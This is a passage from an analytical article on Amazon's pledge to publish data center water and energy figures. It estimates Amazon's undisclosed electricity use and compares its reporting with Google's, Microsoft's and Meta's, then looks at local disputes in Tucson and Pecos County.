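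Amazon has no good reason to leave out a table of earlier totals. Since July, AWS customers have been able to see estimates of the water withdrawn for their own computing each year since 2023. Amazon makes these estimates by dividing all of AWS's withdrawals among customer accounts, so it must already have worldwide totals for 2023 and 2024. Outsiders can't reconstruct those totals because each customer sees only its own share. TechInformed's *AWS gives cloud customers annual water withdrawal estimates* noted that the data also has no fields for the water's source, the amount discharged, or the individual facility.

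Amazon could add some of this detail without changing its position. In August it said it supported reporting the share of water from non-potable or alternative sources and the percentage of operating hours that require cooling water, alongside total volume and water usage effectiveness (WUE). Readers can fairly ask for an explanation if the first report under the October pledge lacks these figures.

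Amazon said in June that a "trusted third-party provider" had assured its 2025 withdrawal and replenishment data, but the announcement didn't name the provider or describe how thorough the review was. A separate review, the *Independent Assurance Statement* from the consulting firm Apex Companies, is easy to mistake for this one. Apex gave limited assurance on the method AWS uses to divide its water among customers, and stated that AWS's total withdrawal was outside the scope of its work.

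The 2026 methodology allows either an outside provider "or internal audit experts" to check yearly progress toward the water positive goal. In the earlier version, Amazon promised a "trusted assurance expert" and didn't mention internal auditors. An internal audit can catch errors like those in the Georgia sheet, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the result. For the 2026 total, readers should look for a signed statement that names the reviewer, gives the level of assurance and lists worldwide withdrawals among the figures covered. Amazon includes its assurance statements with the data tables in the appendix to its full sustainability report.

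## Checking the energy figures

Amazon has published a worldwide total for its data centers' water use, but not for their electricity use. The data tables in its *2025 Sustainability Report* list the company's emissions since 2019 and its renewable energy projects by country, but not how much electricity it used in 2025, either in its data centers or across the company.

Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Report Framework Summary* is an index of its answers to the standard questions in international reporting frameworks. The "Energy consumption" row refers readers to the climate chapter and data tables of the main report, but neither gives a total for energy use. Ernst & Young's two reports titled *Independent Accountants' Review Report*, one on Amazon's emissions and the other on its renewable energy, don't give one either. CDP, a nonprofit, has a questionnaire that asks companies for their energy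 use in megawatt-hours (MWh). Amazon encourages its suppliers to share their climate plans through CDP, but the energy rows of the framework summary cite no CDP response from Amazon itself.

Some news coverage gave the impression that Amazon had published an energy total. Axios' *Amazon's AI expansion drives emissions to record high* mentioned a "new disclosure", but this was the water figure. It also described "a 34% increase in electricity", which was an increase in emissions from electricity. TechRadar ran Hale's article under a headline about Amazon using more energy than New Zealand, but the comparison seems to have been of emissions. Amazon's emissions of 80.85 million metric tons are slightly higher than New Zealand's, but it gave no energy total to compare with the country's.

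Amazon must have a company-wide total, because it couldn't otherwise calculate what percentage of its electricity it had matched with renewable energy.

### What the published figures cover

The table uses terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kWh.

| Figure for 2025 | What it covers | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| PUE of 1.14 | AWS data centers worldwide | How much electricity they used |
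| 100% renewable matching | All of Amazon, over the year | Which hours and which grids the renewable power served |
| 42 gigawatts of carbon-free capacity | All of Amazon's projects, including unfinished ones | How much was running in 2025 |
| 131 TWh of carbon-free energy a year | Probably the same projects once they are all running | How much they generated in 2025 |
| 34% rise in emissions from purchased electricity | All of Amazon, after counting its renewable purchases | How much electricity use rose, and how much of the rise came from data centers |

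The 131 TWh seems to be the yearly output Amazon expects from its finished portfolio, although Amazon lists it among the things it "achieved" in 2025. If 42 gigawatts ran at full power all year, they would generate 368 TWh. The 131 TWh is 36% of that, a plausible rate for a finished mix of solar, wind and nuclear. If only half the capacity had been running, it would have needed to average 71% of full power, far more than solar and wind farms can manage. Amazon also says the portfolio could power 13 million US homes "once fully operational". Dividing 131 TWh among those homes gives about 10,000 kWh each, close to what a typical household uses, so both figures seem to describe the finished portfolio. The 131 TWh therefore doesn't show that Amazon already produces more clean power than it uses.

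The 34% rise is from 2.80 to 3.74 million metric tons. These are market-based figures, which give a company credit for the renewable power and certificates it buys. Location-based figures use the average emissions of the grids where the company operates. Ernst & Young gave Amazon's location-based emissions in a footnote as 21.82 million tons, nearly six times the market-based figure. If Amazon used that number in its footprint, purchased electricity would account for about 22% of its emissions instead of the 5% it reports.

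The figure also includes warehouses, shops, offices and delivery van charging. Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge* noted that Amazon doesn't report emissions for AWS separately.

### Estimating the missing total

Readers can estimate the electricity use of Amazon's data centers from its water total, WUE and PUE:

9.4 billion liters ÷ 0.12 liters per kWh = about 78 TWh of IT load

78 TWh × 1.14 = about 89 TWh in all

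That is a steady draw of about 10 gigawatts. Rounding in the three inputs alone means the answer could be anywhere from about 85 to 94 TWh, mostly because a WUE of 0.12 could be anything from 0.115 to 0.125.

The calculation also assumes that the three figures cover the same sites, but the WUE seems to leave out colocation sites, which the water total includes. If these sites do a fifth of AWS's computing, as they did in 2024, and use no cooling water, the 78 TWh covers only the other four-fifths, and the full IT load is about 98 TWh. If they do the same share but use twice as much water per kWh as Amazon's other sites, the full IT load is about 65 TWh. With a PUE of 1.14 throughout, total energy use is about 112 TWh in the first case and 74 TWh in the second, a much wider range than rounding gives.

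The location-based emissions provide a separate check. An average US grid emits roughly 0.35 metric tons per MWh. At that rate, Amazon's 21.82 million tons would correspond to about 62 TWh, including the electricity used by its warehouses and shops. For the data centers alone to have used 89 TWh, Amazon's grids would have to emit at least 30% less per MWh than the US average. That's possible, because Amazon has data centers in places with a lot of hydro or nuclear power, but it also has them in India and Ohio, where grids burn more coal and gas.

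The 89 TWh figure is therefore probably too high. Colocation sites that use a lot of water could explain part of the gap. Amazon's emissions figures might also leave out some of the electricity that landlords use to cool shared buildings, since Amazon counts only operations it controls. Until Amazon publishes a total, I would estimate that its data centers used between 50 and 90 TWh in 2025.

The same method gives a rough growth rate. Amazon says that water withdrawals at the sites it owns and operates fell by 2%, while water use per kWh fell by 20%:

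0.98 ÷ 0.80 = 1.225

So the IT load at those sites grew by about 22%. But Amazon may have calculated the 20% from rounded WUE figures, 0.15 for 2024 and 0.12 for 2025. If so, the true growth could be between about 14% and 32%. We also can't infer much from this estimate about leased and shared sites, which may have grown faster.

If electricity use across Amazon also grew by about 22%, the 34% rise in emissions means that each unit of electricity caused about 9% more emissions in 2025 than in 2024. Electricity use probably grew more slowly in warehouses and shops than in data centers, which would make the increase per unit larger. Amazon attributes the rise in emissions to electricity use in data centers and the electrification of buildings and deliveries. It doesn't mention whether its electricity supply became dirtier, but a published electricity total would let readers check whether it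 did.

The 2026 total should be much higher than the 2025 total. The 1.2 gigawatts that AWS added in the last quarter of 2025 could use more than 10 TWh a year at full load, and almost none of that would have counted toward the 2025 total. The first report could plausibly show an increase of 20% or 30%.

### How Amazon reaches 100%

Ernst & Young set out the formula behind Amazon's renewable percentage:

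Renewable % = (energy from Amazon's renewable projects + renewable energy already in the grid) ÷ electricity Amazon used × 100

Amazon doesn't have to buy as much renewable power as it uses, because the renewable power already on the grid counts too. If it used 80 TWh and a quarter of the power on its local grids were renewable, it could count 20 TWh from the grid and would need only 60 TWh from its own projects.

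Some of the rest may come from certificates alone. A renewable energy certificate represents one MWh of renewable generation, and a wind farm can sell it separately from the electricity. Amazon buys these "unbundled" certificates when its projects generate less than it forecast. Amazon's *Renewable Energy Methodology* (2025) also allows it to buy extra certificates to match the expected output of projects it has contracted, which take two to three years to start operating. Amazon may be able to use certificates from existing wind farms in place of power from its own unfinished ones. That would tend to add less clean power than a new project, because the existing farm would probably have run anyway. Amazon doesn't publish how much of its 100% comes from unbundled certificates, so it would be worth asking for that figure.

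Amazon aims to buy renewable power on the same grids where it uses electricity, but the formula uses worldwide totals. Spain has about 37% of Amazon's solar and wind capacity in Europe, according to S&P Global (2026). In Singapore, where AWS runs several data centers, Amazon lists only 67 megawatts of projects. At typical output for solar panels there, these projects would generate less than 100 million kWh a year, while the invented data center alone uses 120 million. Under the formula, Amazon can make up the difference with a surplus elsewhere.

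Under market-based rules, a certificate generally reduces a company's reported emissions only in the market it comes from. Surplus certificates from Spain can raise the share of electricity Amazon matches worldwide, but they can't reduce the emissions it reports for Singapore. This probably explains much of why Amazon can match 100% of its electricity and still report 3.74 million tons of emissions from it.

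Amazon has a serious argument for investing beyond the grids that supply its data centers, but the argument is about how to cut the most emissions and doesn't show a town what powers the data center next door. In ESG Dive's *How we’re using less, doing more and investing where it counts*, an article that Amazon sponsored, the company describes an "emissions-first approach" of investing in grids that run mainly on fossil fuels. A solar farm there displaces more coal and gas than one on a grid that is already clean, and the atmosphere benefits equally wherever the emissions fall. However, a matching percentage doesn't measure these avoided emissions.

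### Four possible carbon-free shares

Amazon could calculate its promised carbon-free share over the year or hour by hour, and could count clean power from anywhere or only from the grids where it operates. Suppose a company has a southern and a northern data center on separate grids. Each uses 100 million kWh a year, half by day and half by night. The company buys 140 million kWh of solar power on the southern grid, all of it during the day, and 60 million kWh of wind power on the northern grid, spread evenly over day and night. Leaving aside any other clean power on the grids, its carbon-free share could be any of these:

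| | Power from anywhere | Power from the same grid |
|---|---|---|
| Matched over the year | 100% | 80% |
| Matched hour by hour | 65% | 55% |

- **Yearly, anywhere:** The company bought 200 million kWh and used 200 million.
- **Yearly, same grid:** The southern site can use only 100 million of its 140 million kWh of solar power. With the northern wind power, that makes 160 million out of 200 million.
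- **Hourly, anywhere:** By day, the company has more than the 100 million kWh it needs. At night, it has only 30 million kWh of wind power for the same need, so it covers 130 million in all.
- **Hourly, same grid:** The southern site covers its 50 million kWh by day and nothing at night. The northern site covers 30 million by day and 30 million at night, for a total of 110 million.

Counting the grids' other clean power would raise the lower figures. Nuclear power could make a large difference because reactors run day and night. Amazon has a contract with Talen Energy for 1,900 megawatts of nuclear power through 2042.

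The strictest measure also has a drawback. If the company moved its solar purchase to a coal-heavy grid where it had no data centers, it might prevent more emissions, but its yearly same-grid share would fall from 80% to 30%. I'd therefore want Amazon to publish an hourly, same-grid share alongside an estimate of avoided emissions, so readers could see what serves its data centers and what its other projects achieve.

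Amazon Science's *How we count carbon emissions from electricity matters* acknowledges that emissions from electricity vary "based on time and location". But Amazon also co-founded the Emissions First Partnership, which campaigns for accounting rules that would give companies credit for avoiding emissions on other grids, so an hourly, same-grid share would be an unexpected choice. Readers should check the rule behind Amazon's percentage before comparing it with any other company's.

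### The 2030 carbon intensity goal

On 17 November, Amazon set a goal of cutting emissions per MWh by 65% between 2019 and 2030. According to Hurst, this goal follows the International Energy Agency's path to net-zero emissions by 2050.

Amazon may already have met the goal. Joshi (2026), in *How Amazon’s new climate target helps its fossil fuel expansion frenzy*, estimated that it had done so by 2021, but noted that the estimate relied on assumptions because Amazon hasn't published the data. Amazon's own emissions series makes it possible to test this estimate by calculating, for each year, how much the company's electricity use would need to have grown since 2019 for its intensity to be 65% lower.

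| | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based emissions from purchased electricity (million metric tons) | 5.50 | 4.07 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 3.74 |
| Electricity use needed to meet the goal (multiple of 2019) | | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

I'm unsure about 2021, because Amazon's electricity use would have had to more than double in two years. By 2023, it needed to be only 1.4 times the 2019 level, which is very likely given how fast Amazon was building data centers. Even after the bad year in 2025, it needed to be only about twice the 2019 level. Amazon's revenue was about 2.6 times its 2019 level by then, and its electricity use probably grew at least as much.

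This test assumes that the goal uses market-based emissions. On a location-based count, a 65% cut would be very hard to achieve, because it would depend on the grids getting cleaner that quickly. Amazon also changed some of its accounting methods from 2022, so the years aren't perfectly comparable.

Joshi argues that Amazon may have set a weak goal to make room for emissions from new gas plants, such as the one at Pecos, Texas. He is speculating about motive, and Hurst gives a different one, that customers need a clear near-term path to follow. Whatever the motive, if Amazon used six times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2019, the goal would allow about 11.6 million tons of emissions, three times as much as in 2025. A gas plant that supplied 10 TWh a year would emit roughly 4 million tons, more than Amazon reported for all its purchased electricity in 2025. If Amazon ran such a plant itself,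 a total for purchased electricity would leave out its output, so the yearly report needs to include power that Amazon generates on site.

Following the Energy Agency's path doesn't remove the need for a total either. The path combines cleaner power with assumptions about how much electricity the world will use. A company can match the path's shift to cleaner power and still emit more each year if its own demand grows much faster than the world's.

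A company's emissions intensity can fall while its total emissions rise. Between 2019 and 2025, Amazon cut its emissions per dollar of revenue by 38%, but its revenue grew by 156%, so its total emissions rose by 58%.

If Amazon publishes the new intensity measure in tons per MWh, anyone can also calculate its electricity use by dividing its emissions by that number. For example, 3.74 million tons at 0.05 tons per MWh would mean about 75 TWh. This calculation won't be possible if Amazon publishes only a percentage cut since 2019, without the baseline that Clancy found missing.

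## Comparing Amazon with Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta all publish their total electricity use, and Amazon doesn't. In July 2026 Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies AI's environmental footprint at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, ranked the four companies on transparency alone. Meta came first, Google and Microsoft were in a "toss-up" for second, and Amazon came last because it disclosed the fewest figures, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026).

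Amazon made its pledge three months later. In the table below, the "under the pledge" column shows the least it would have to publish. Google's figures come mainly from schedules that Ernst & Young reviewed. The Microsoft column covers fiscal 2025, the year to June 2025, and comes mainly from Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). The Meta column covers 2024 and comes from Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). Meta released its next report on 19 November 2026. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) reported that Meta's electricity use rose by 35% in 2025, which would bring it to about 24.9 TWh.

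| | Amazon before the pledge | Amazon under the pledge | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company electricity (TWh) | None | Not promised | 43.6 (2025) | 37.0 (fiscal 2025) | 18.4 (2024) |
| Data center electricity (TWh) | None | Yearly "energy use" | 42.4 (2025) | 15.9, owned sites only (fiscal 2025) | 18.1 (2024) |
| Water withdrawn by data centers (billion liters) | 9.4 (2025) | Yearly "water use" | 51.3 (2025) | 4.7, owned sites only; 13.3 for the company (fiscal 2025) | 4.1 (2024) |
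| Water consumed by data centers (billion liters) | None | Unclear | 39.8 (2025) | 8.2 for the company (fiscal 2025) | 3.0 (2024) |
| PUE | 1.14 (2025) | Yearly | About 1.09 (2025) | On a separate web page | 1.08 (2024) |
| WUE | 0.12 (2025) | Yearly | None | 0.27 (fiscal 2025) | 0.19 (2024) |
| Water used to generate its electricity (billion liters) | None | Not promised | None | None | 72.2 (2024) |
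| Most local electricity figure | None | Not promised | World region | Metropolitan area | Site |
| Most local water figure | State, for some states | Not promised | Town or county | Metropolitan area | Site |
| Years published | One for total water, five for WUE | One more each year | Five for data center electricity | Six for the company, one for sites | Five for most figures |
| Outside review | Unnamed reviewer, for water | Not promised | Limited assurance, including water by site | Limited assurance, but not for sites | Limited assurance for selected figures |

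According to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, Google said its data centers use 83% less overhead energy than the industry average. If that average is a PUE of about 1.54, Google's PUE is an estimated 1.09.

Microsoft has the biggest gap of the three in its electricity figures. Its local figures cover only data centers it owns and add up to 43% of the company's electricity. The rest goes to leased data centers, offices and everything else, and Microsoft doesn't say how much goes to each.

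The growth rates are easier to compare. Google's data centers used almost 39% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. Microsoft's use rose by 24% in fiscal 2025. New Energy World's *Big tech counts the energy costs of AI* (2026) gives a 35% increase for Amazon, but this is probably a misreading of the 34% rise in Amazon's emissions from purchased electricity, because the article attributes the increase to the same causes that Amazon gave for the rise in emissions.

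Several years of data also let readers see when a company corrects its earlier figures. In June, Trellis put Microsoft's water withdrawals for 2024 at about 2.7 billion gallons, or 10.2 billion liters. A month later, Microsoft reported 11.6 billion liters for fiscal 2024 in its new tables, because it had found withdrawals it hadn't reported and changed some of its methods. It recalculated every year back to fiscal 2020, so the trend is still valid.

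### Three data centers in Nebraska and Iowa

Google and Meta both have data centers in Sarpy County, Nebraska, just south of Omaha. Microsoft has data centers about 130 miles east, around Des Moines, Iowa. The two areas have similar climates, so these sites are a good test of what a neighbor can learn from company reports.

Google's data center in Papillion withdrew 678 million gallons of water in 2025, or about 1.9 million gallons a day. It discharged 130 million and consumed the other 548 million. It withdrew 532 million in 2024, according to Government Technology, so withdrawals rose 27% in a year. Residents can't tell whether the site did more computing or cooled it less efficiently, because Google publishes electricity use only by world region. Some towns don't get their own water figure either, because Google groups 7.5% of its data centers' withdrawals under "other data center locations".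 Latitude Media therefore slightly overstated Google's disclosure in June when it said the company reports on every municipality where it operates.

For its data center in the same county, Meta reports less detail on water but also reports electricity use. The Sarpy data center used 1.26 TWh of electricity and withdrew 142 million liters of water (about 38 million gallons) in 2024, up from 0.52 TWh and 108 million liters in 2020. Electricity use more than doubled while withdrawals rose by 31%, so water withdrawn per kWh fell by almost half. Meta doesn't report water consumption for each site, and it leaves out water used for construction, which came to about 1 billion liters across all its projects in 2024.

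In 2024, Google's Papillion site withdrew 14 times as much water as Meta's site. Meta's site withdrew about 0.11 liters for each kWh of electricity it used. At that rate, Google's site would have had to use nearly 18 TWh to withdraw as much water as it did, which is more than half the electricity that all of Google's data centers used that year. The two companies must cool their buildings in very different ways.

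Microsoft's Des Moines data centers used 2.15 TWh in fiscal 2025 and withdrew 264 million liters of water, or about 0.12 liters per kWh. None of the water came from recycled or other non-potable sources. Microsoft also reports that its projects returned 122 million liters to the area's watersheds, less than half of what it withdrew. The figures cover the whole Des Moines metropolitan area, so a neighbor of one campus can't tell how much that campus used. They leave out leased buildings, and some may be estimates, since Microsoft estimates water use where it has no direct data. This was the first year Microsoft published these figures, and de Vries-Gao called them "a significant improvement in transparency".

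People who live near an Amazon data center can learn at most how much water Amazon's data centers use across their state, and only if AWS publishes a fact sheet for that state. Google, Microsoft and Meta don't tell residents how much water a nearby data center uses on the hottest day either.

### Amazon's claim to use the least water

When Amazon published its first water total in June 2026, it also compared its WUE with its rivals'. It reported 0.12 liters per kWh for itself, 0.19 for Meta, 0.27 for Microsoft, 1.15 for Google and an industry average of 0.84. The comparison needs several corrections because these figures don't all measure the same thing, but Amazon still has the lowest WUE when the companies are measured the same way.

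Amazon compared its own 2025 figure with 2024 figures for Meta and Google. It had little choice but to use their 2024 figures, because Google's 2025 data appeared at the end of June and Meta's in November. But it could have used its own 2024 figure, 0.15, and still come first. Meta's 0.19 would then have been 27% higher than Amazon's figure instead of 58% higher.

Meta has probably narrowed the gap since. Harder reported that Meta's direct water consumption fell by 4% in 2025. Its electricity use rose by 35%, so its water consumption per kWh fell by about 29%, which would lower a WUE of 0.19 to about 0.14.

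Amazon counts water withdrawn, while Meta's figure of 0.19 appears to count water consumed, which favors Meta in the comparison. Meta's data centers withdrew 0.23 liters per kWh of electricity they used in 2024. Per kWh of IT load, they withdrew about 0.25 liters and consumed about 0.18.

Microsoft's figure of 0.27 liters per kWh has a similar problem. The company's owned sites withdrew 0.30 liters of water per kWh of total electricity in fiscal 2025. The figure per kWh of IT load must be higher, because IT equipment uses only part of that electricity. The 0.27 figure must therefore leave out some of the water or cover a different set of data centers.

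Google's 1.15 is the most disputed number. The CSR Journal's *Amazon Says Its Data Centres Used Over 9 Billion Litres of Water* objects that it reportedly covers only the data centers that run Google's AI model Gemini, and that these need more cooling. The number probably does come from Google's work on Gemini, because in August 2025 Google estimated that a typical text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, which implies about 1.2 liters per kWh of IT load.

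The objection to the source is reasonable, but it doesn't improve Google's score, because 1.15 liters per kWh is also about right for Google as a whole. In 2024 its data centers used about 30.6 TWh of electricity. Their water withdrawals came to just under 9.9 billion gallons, and they consumed about four-fifths of that, or 7.9 billion. After subtracting overhead electricity, that gives about 1.33 liters withdrawn and 1.07 liters consumed per kWh of IT load, and 1.15 lies between them. Google's actual water use per kWh may be higher, because its electricity total includes computers in buildings shared with other tenants, while its water total leaves those buildings out.

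The industry average of 0.84 comes from a study that de Vries-Gao published in January, using International Energy Agency data on the water and electricity use of data centers worldwide. It isn't an average of company reports, which would be hard to calculate because many companies don't publish the figure. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), a white paper on the website of the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, found that seven of the 20 largest operators don't publish a WUE. In his study, de Vries-Gao called for more detailed disclosure to improve the estimate. Amazon's claim to be seven times better than average is arithmetically correct (0.84 ÷ 0.12 = 7), but the average is rough, and comparing Amazon with its rivals is a harder test.

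The fairest comparison the published data allow is water withdrawn per kWh of all data center electricity:

| | Water withdrawn (billion liters) | Electricity (TWh) | Liters per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2025) | | | 0.11 |
| Meta (2024) | 4.1 | 18.1 | 0.23 |
| Microsoft, owned sites (fiscal 2025) | 4.7 | 15.9 | 0.30 |
| Google (2025) | 51.3 | 42.4 | 1.21 |

Amazon's 0.11 is its WUE divided by its PUE because no electricity total is available, so it is the only figure in the table that outsiders can't recalculate from totals. If Amazon's data centers used only 50 TWh in 2025, the bottom of the range estimated earlier, its published water total would work out to 0.19 liters per kWh. That would still be the lowest of the four figures in the table, though Meta's figure for 2025 could well be lower.

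The white paper on Koomey's site reached a similar result, with AWS lowest and Meta second lowest. AWS paid for the research, but the authors say they kept full editorial independence. They also warn that companies almost never make clear how they treat reclaimed wastewater. Koomey and Schmidt (2026) argue in *An empirical assessment of data center sites using reclaimed municipal wastewater* that such water does much less environmental harm than other sources. Microsoft's sites in Quincy, Washington, withdrew 0.94 liters per kWh in fiscal 2025, but 74% of it was non-potable, which leaves about 0.24 liters of drinking water per kWh.

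Google publishes no companywide WUE because, it argues, a global average hides its practice of judging the risk to each local water source. It says it uses air cooling or recycled water where a source is at high risk. Its figures give this some support, since its Phoenix data center withdrew only half a million gallons in 2025, compared with 1.7 billion in Council Bluffs, Iowa. The argument is a good reason to publish local figures, as Google does, but a weak reason to omit the average, which anyone can now estimate.

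Two weeks after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft (2026) reported in *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* that WUE at its Phoenix data centers had improved by 23% in fiscal 2025, and that it was extending the changes behind this improvement to similar sites worldwide. Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026) reported that Microsoft had improved a key measure of water efficiency by 25% since 2022 and aims for 40% by 2030. If that measure is WUE, meeting the goal would bring it to about 0.22, still well above what Amazon reports today.

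The companies' progress in returning water is also hard to compare, because Amazon and Google calculate it differently. Google says it replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78% of its freshwater consumption. Amazon bases its 75% on withdrawals, and Google replenished only about 52% of what it withdrew.

### Less water can mean more electricity

Amazon uses more electricity to keep its WUE low. Koomey and Schmidt explain that cooling computers with water usually takes less energy than cooling them with air. Amazon's PUE is higher than Google's or Meta's. The next table applies each company's averages to the invented data center, which has an IT load of 100 million kWh a year.

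| | Overhead electricity (million kWh) | Water withdrawn (million liters) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (2025) | 14 | 12 |
| Meta (2024) | 8 | 25 |
| Google (2025) | About 9 | About 132 |

Whether Amazon's approach saves water overall depends on how much water the power plants supplying its data centers use. Meta is the only one of the four companies that publishes an estimate of this kind. In 2024, the plants that supplied Meta's electricity consumed an estimated 72.2 billion liters (3.9 liters per kWh), about 24 times what its data centers consumed directly.

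At that rate, Meta's approach uses less water overall than Amazon's, and Google's uses more. With Meta's averages, the hypothetical data center would withdraw 13 million liters more on site than with Amazon's, but it would use 6 million kWh less, saving about 24 million liters at power plants. With Google's averages, it would use about 5 million kWh less than with Amazon's, saving about 20 million liters at power plants, but it would withdraw 120 million liters more on site. Meta also ranked first for PUE and WUE together in the white paper on Koomey's site.

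Using Meta's rate also changes the result of replacing the invented data center's wet pads with electric chillers. The switch would save 15 million liters on site, but the power plants would consume 39 million liters more, so total water use would rise.

Meta's rate may not apply to Amazon, because the water used per kWh depends heavily on the grid. Meta also publishes a much lower figure, 5.1 billion liters, based on the renewable energy it has under contract. That figure has the same weakness as yearly renewable matching. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the water research nonprofit Pacific Institute, told Axios that holding tech companies accountable for this water is "probably not totally fair". But he also called the question legitimate and said it would push companies toward renewable energy that needs little water.

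Location can affect a data center's WUE as much as engineering does. Amazon acknowledges in *Water AI Nexus report provides roadmap for water sustainability* that WUE varies by both location and cooling design. Microsoft's sites in Phoenix withdrew about 1.03 liters per kWh in fiscal 2025, about 75 times the 0.014 liters per kWh withdrawn in Dublin. If the Phoenix sites had used water at Dublin's rate, Microsoft's average across its owned sites would have been about a fifth lower. A company can therefore improve its average WUE by building new data centers in cool places, without saving any water at its existing ones.

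Meta's direct water consumption fell by 4% in 2025, but it rose by 24% in highly water-stressed regions. Those regions accounted for 24% of Meta's water consumption in 2024, so their share would have reached about 31% in 2025.

### Where the pledge leaves Amazon

Amazon isn't the first to promise yearly figures. Meta's *Advancing Water Stewardship in Our Data Center Communities* (2025), published ten months before Amazon's pledge, commits the company to keep disclosing the water and energy used at its operational data centers. Google has also committed to keep publishing water use by location.

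Amazon's promise to publish a carbon-free share is harder to compare with the other companies' reporting, because the figure depends on how Amazon chooses to calculate it. Google, Microsoft and Meta can all report 100% renewable electricity when they match purchases to use over a whole year. Google also reports the share it can cover when it allocates renewable electricity by region, which was 83% overall in 2025 and only 15% in Asia Pacific. It is working toward matching its use hour by hour on each grid. New Project Media wrote that Google already does this, but Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) put the clean share at Google's data center in Mesa, Arizona, at 86%.

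Microsoft's reporting shows how much certificates can affect a company's figures. In February 2025 it stopped using certificates bought separately from electricity under short-term deals. The renewable electricity it bought or generated fell from 100% of its use in fiscal 2024 to 93% in fiscal 2025, and its market-based emissions from purchased energy rose from 0.26 million to 2.7 million metric tons. Microsoft can still report 100% by another measure, which also counts the renewable power already on the grid.

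The table below assumes that Amazon publishes worldwide totals for its data centers, counts water withdrawn and matches its energy over the year.

| | Compared with Google | Compared with Microsoft | Compared with Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center electricity | Level | Ahead, because Microsoft has no total for all its data centers | Level |
| Data center water | Behind, because Google also gives consumption | Ahead on a data center total, behind on consumption | Behind, because Meta also gives consumption |
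| PUE and WUE | Ahead, because Google has no WUE | Level | Level |
| Carbon-free share | Behind, because Google breaks its share down by region | Level | Level |
| Local figures | Behind on water | Behind on both | Behind on both |
| Water used by power plants | Level, with neither publishing it | Level, with neither publishing it | Behind |
| Earlier years | Behind | Behind | Behind |
| Outside review | Behind, with no promise of one | Behind, with no promise of one | Behind, with no promise of one |

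The pledge would therefore end Amazon's most obvious omission and put it ahead of Microsoft on data center totals, but it would leave Amazon last on local figures. If Amazon listed electricity and water for each site, as Meta does, and added how much of the water is consumed, as Google does, its report would be more useful to a host town than any rival's. Hurst told Axios in July that Amazon would like to see "one holistic interoperable standard" for the whole industry. No law or common standard yet requires most of these figures, so each company chooses what to compare and how.

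## Testing the pledge against what local critics asked for

Most local critics wanted to know, before officials approved a planned data center, how much energy and water that one site would use. Amazon has promised yearly totals for data centers already running, which is closer to what investors and researchers had asked for. Disputes in Arizona and Texas show why the timing matters to people who live nearby.

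### Tucson and Project Blue

On 1 March 2023, Pima County, Arizona, signed a nondisclosure agreement with AWS about a data center plan called Project Blue. According to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026), the county couldn't even reveal that the talks existed without AWS's written consent, unless public-records law required it. The file name of the published copy suggests that the agreement runs until March 2028.

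The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted to build on 290 acres of county land outside Tucson and have the city annex the site and supply it with water. In June 2025 the county's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell and rezone the land, although officials hadn't told the public which company would use it. Local reporters identified AWS from county records the following month. At crowded public meetings that summer, residents asked who would run the data center, how much water and electricity it would need, and how it would affect their bills. Beale offered to cool the site with reclaimed water, but in August the city council voted unanimously against the project. Beale then turned to a design that didn't use water for cooling and could go ahead outside the city.

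Many residents didn't want such a large user of water and power in the desert on any terms. Critics also objected to the secrecy, which meant that the supervisors sold the land before the public could weigh Amazon's record elsewhere.

If Amazon had made its October promises in 2023, the county could have named the company two years earlier. The yearly report wouldn't have helped, because an unbuilt data center has no water or energy use to report. Amazon's promise about NDAs covers only its own agreements, so a developer like Beale could still ask a county to sign one.

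### Pecos County and the gas plant

*Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (Thomas, 2026) reported in August that Amazon had acquired GW Ranch, a site in Pecos County, West Texas. Amazon plans to build an AI data center campus there with its own gas plant, which would have 35 turbines and a capacity of up to 7.65 gigawatts. The campus will also have solar power and batteries, and will at first run independently of the Texas grid, according to *Amazon defends climate pledge amid massive gas buildout* (Harder, 2026).

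Texas approved the plant's air permit in January, but Amazon didn't confirm that the site was its own until seven months later, after a reporter asked. The public permit documents gave the number of turbines and the maximum emissions. Crews had started clearing land in July, according to *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant*, a campaign page by Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon.

The permit allows 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, about 40% of the emissions Amazon reported for its entire business in 2025. *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant* (Webb, 2026) reported that the plant may emit more greenhouse gas than any other site in the country. Plants usually emit less than their permits allow, but if this one ran at full capacity all year, it would generate 67 TWh, within the range of 50 to 90 TWh estimated earlier for all of Amazon's data centers in 2025.

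Amazon told Thomas that generating power on site "won't raise electricity costs for Texas families", and that it had designed the campus to connect to the grid later. Varun Sivaram, who runs the startup EmeraldAI, told Harder that off-grid projects could raise costs for everyone because they compete with utilities for turbines and other equipment. Sivaram has a stake in the argument, since he leads an alliance that wants data centers to stay on the grid and use less power when it is strained. Amazon's Kara Hurst responded that the grid needs a lot of work and that Amazon is investing in its reliability.

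Critics of the plant mainly want Amazon to stop building it, and reporting wouldn't achieve that. The yearly report could still show how much gas power Amazon's data centers use. The plant's first gigawatt or so is due in 2027, so it shouldn't appear in the report until Amazon publishes that year's figures, probably in 2028. Even then, the report would omit the plant if it gave only a total for purchased electricity, and Amazon could still report a carbon-free share of 100% by matching its yearly electricity use with purchases of carbon-free energy.

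The public learned more about this one plant from the air permit than Amazon has pledged to publish about any site, and learned it before construction began. Amazon could likewise publish a forecast of water and electricity use with each application to build.

### What employees, investors and researchers asked for

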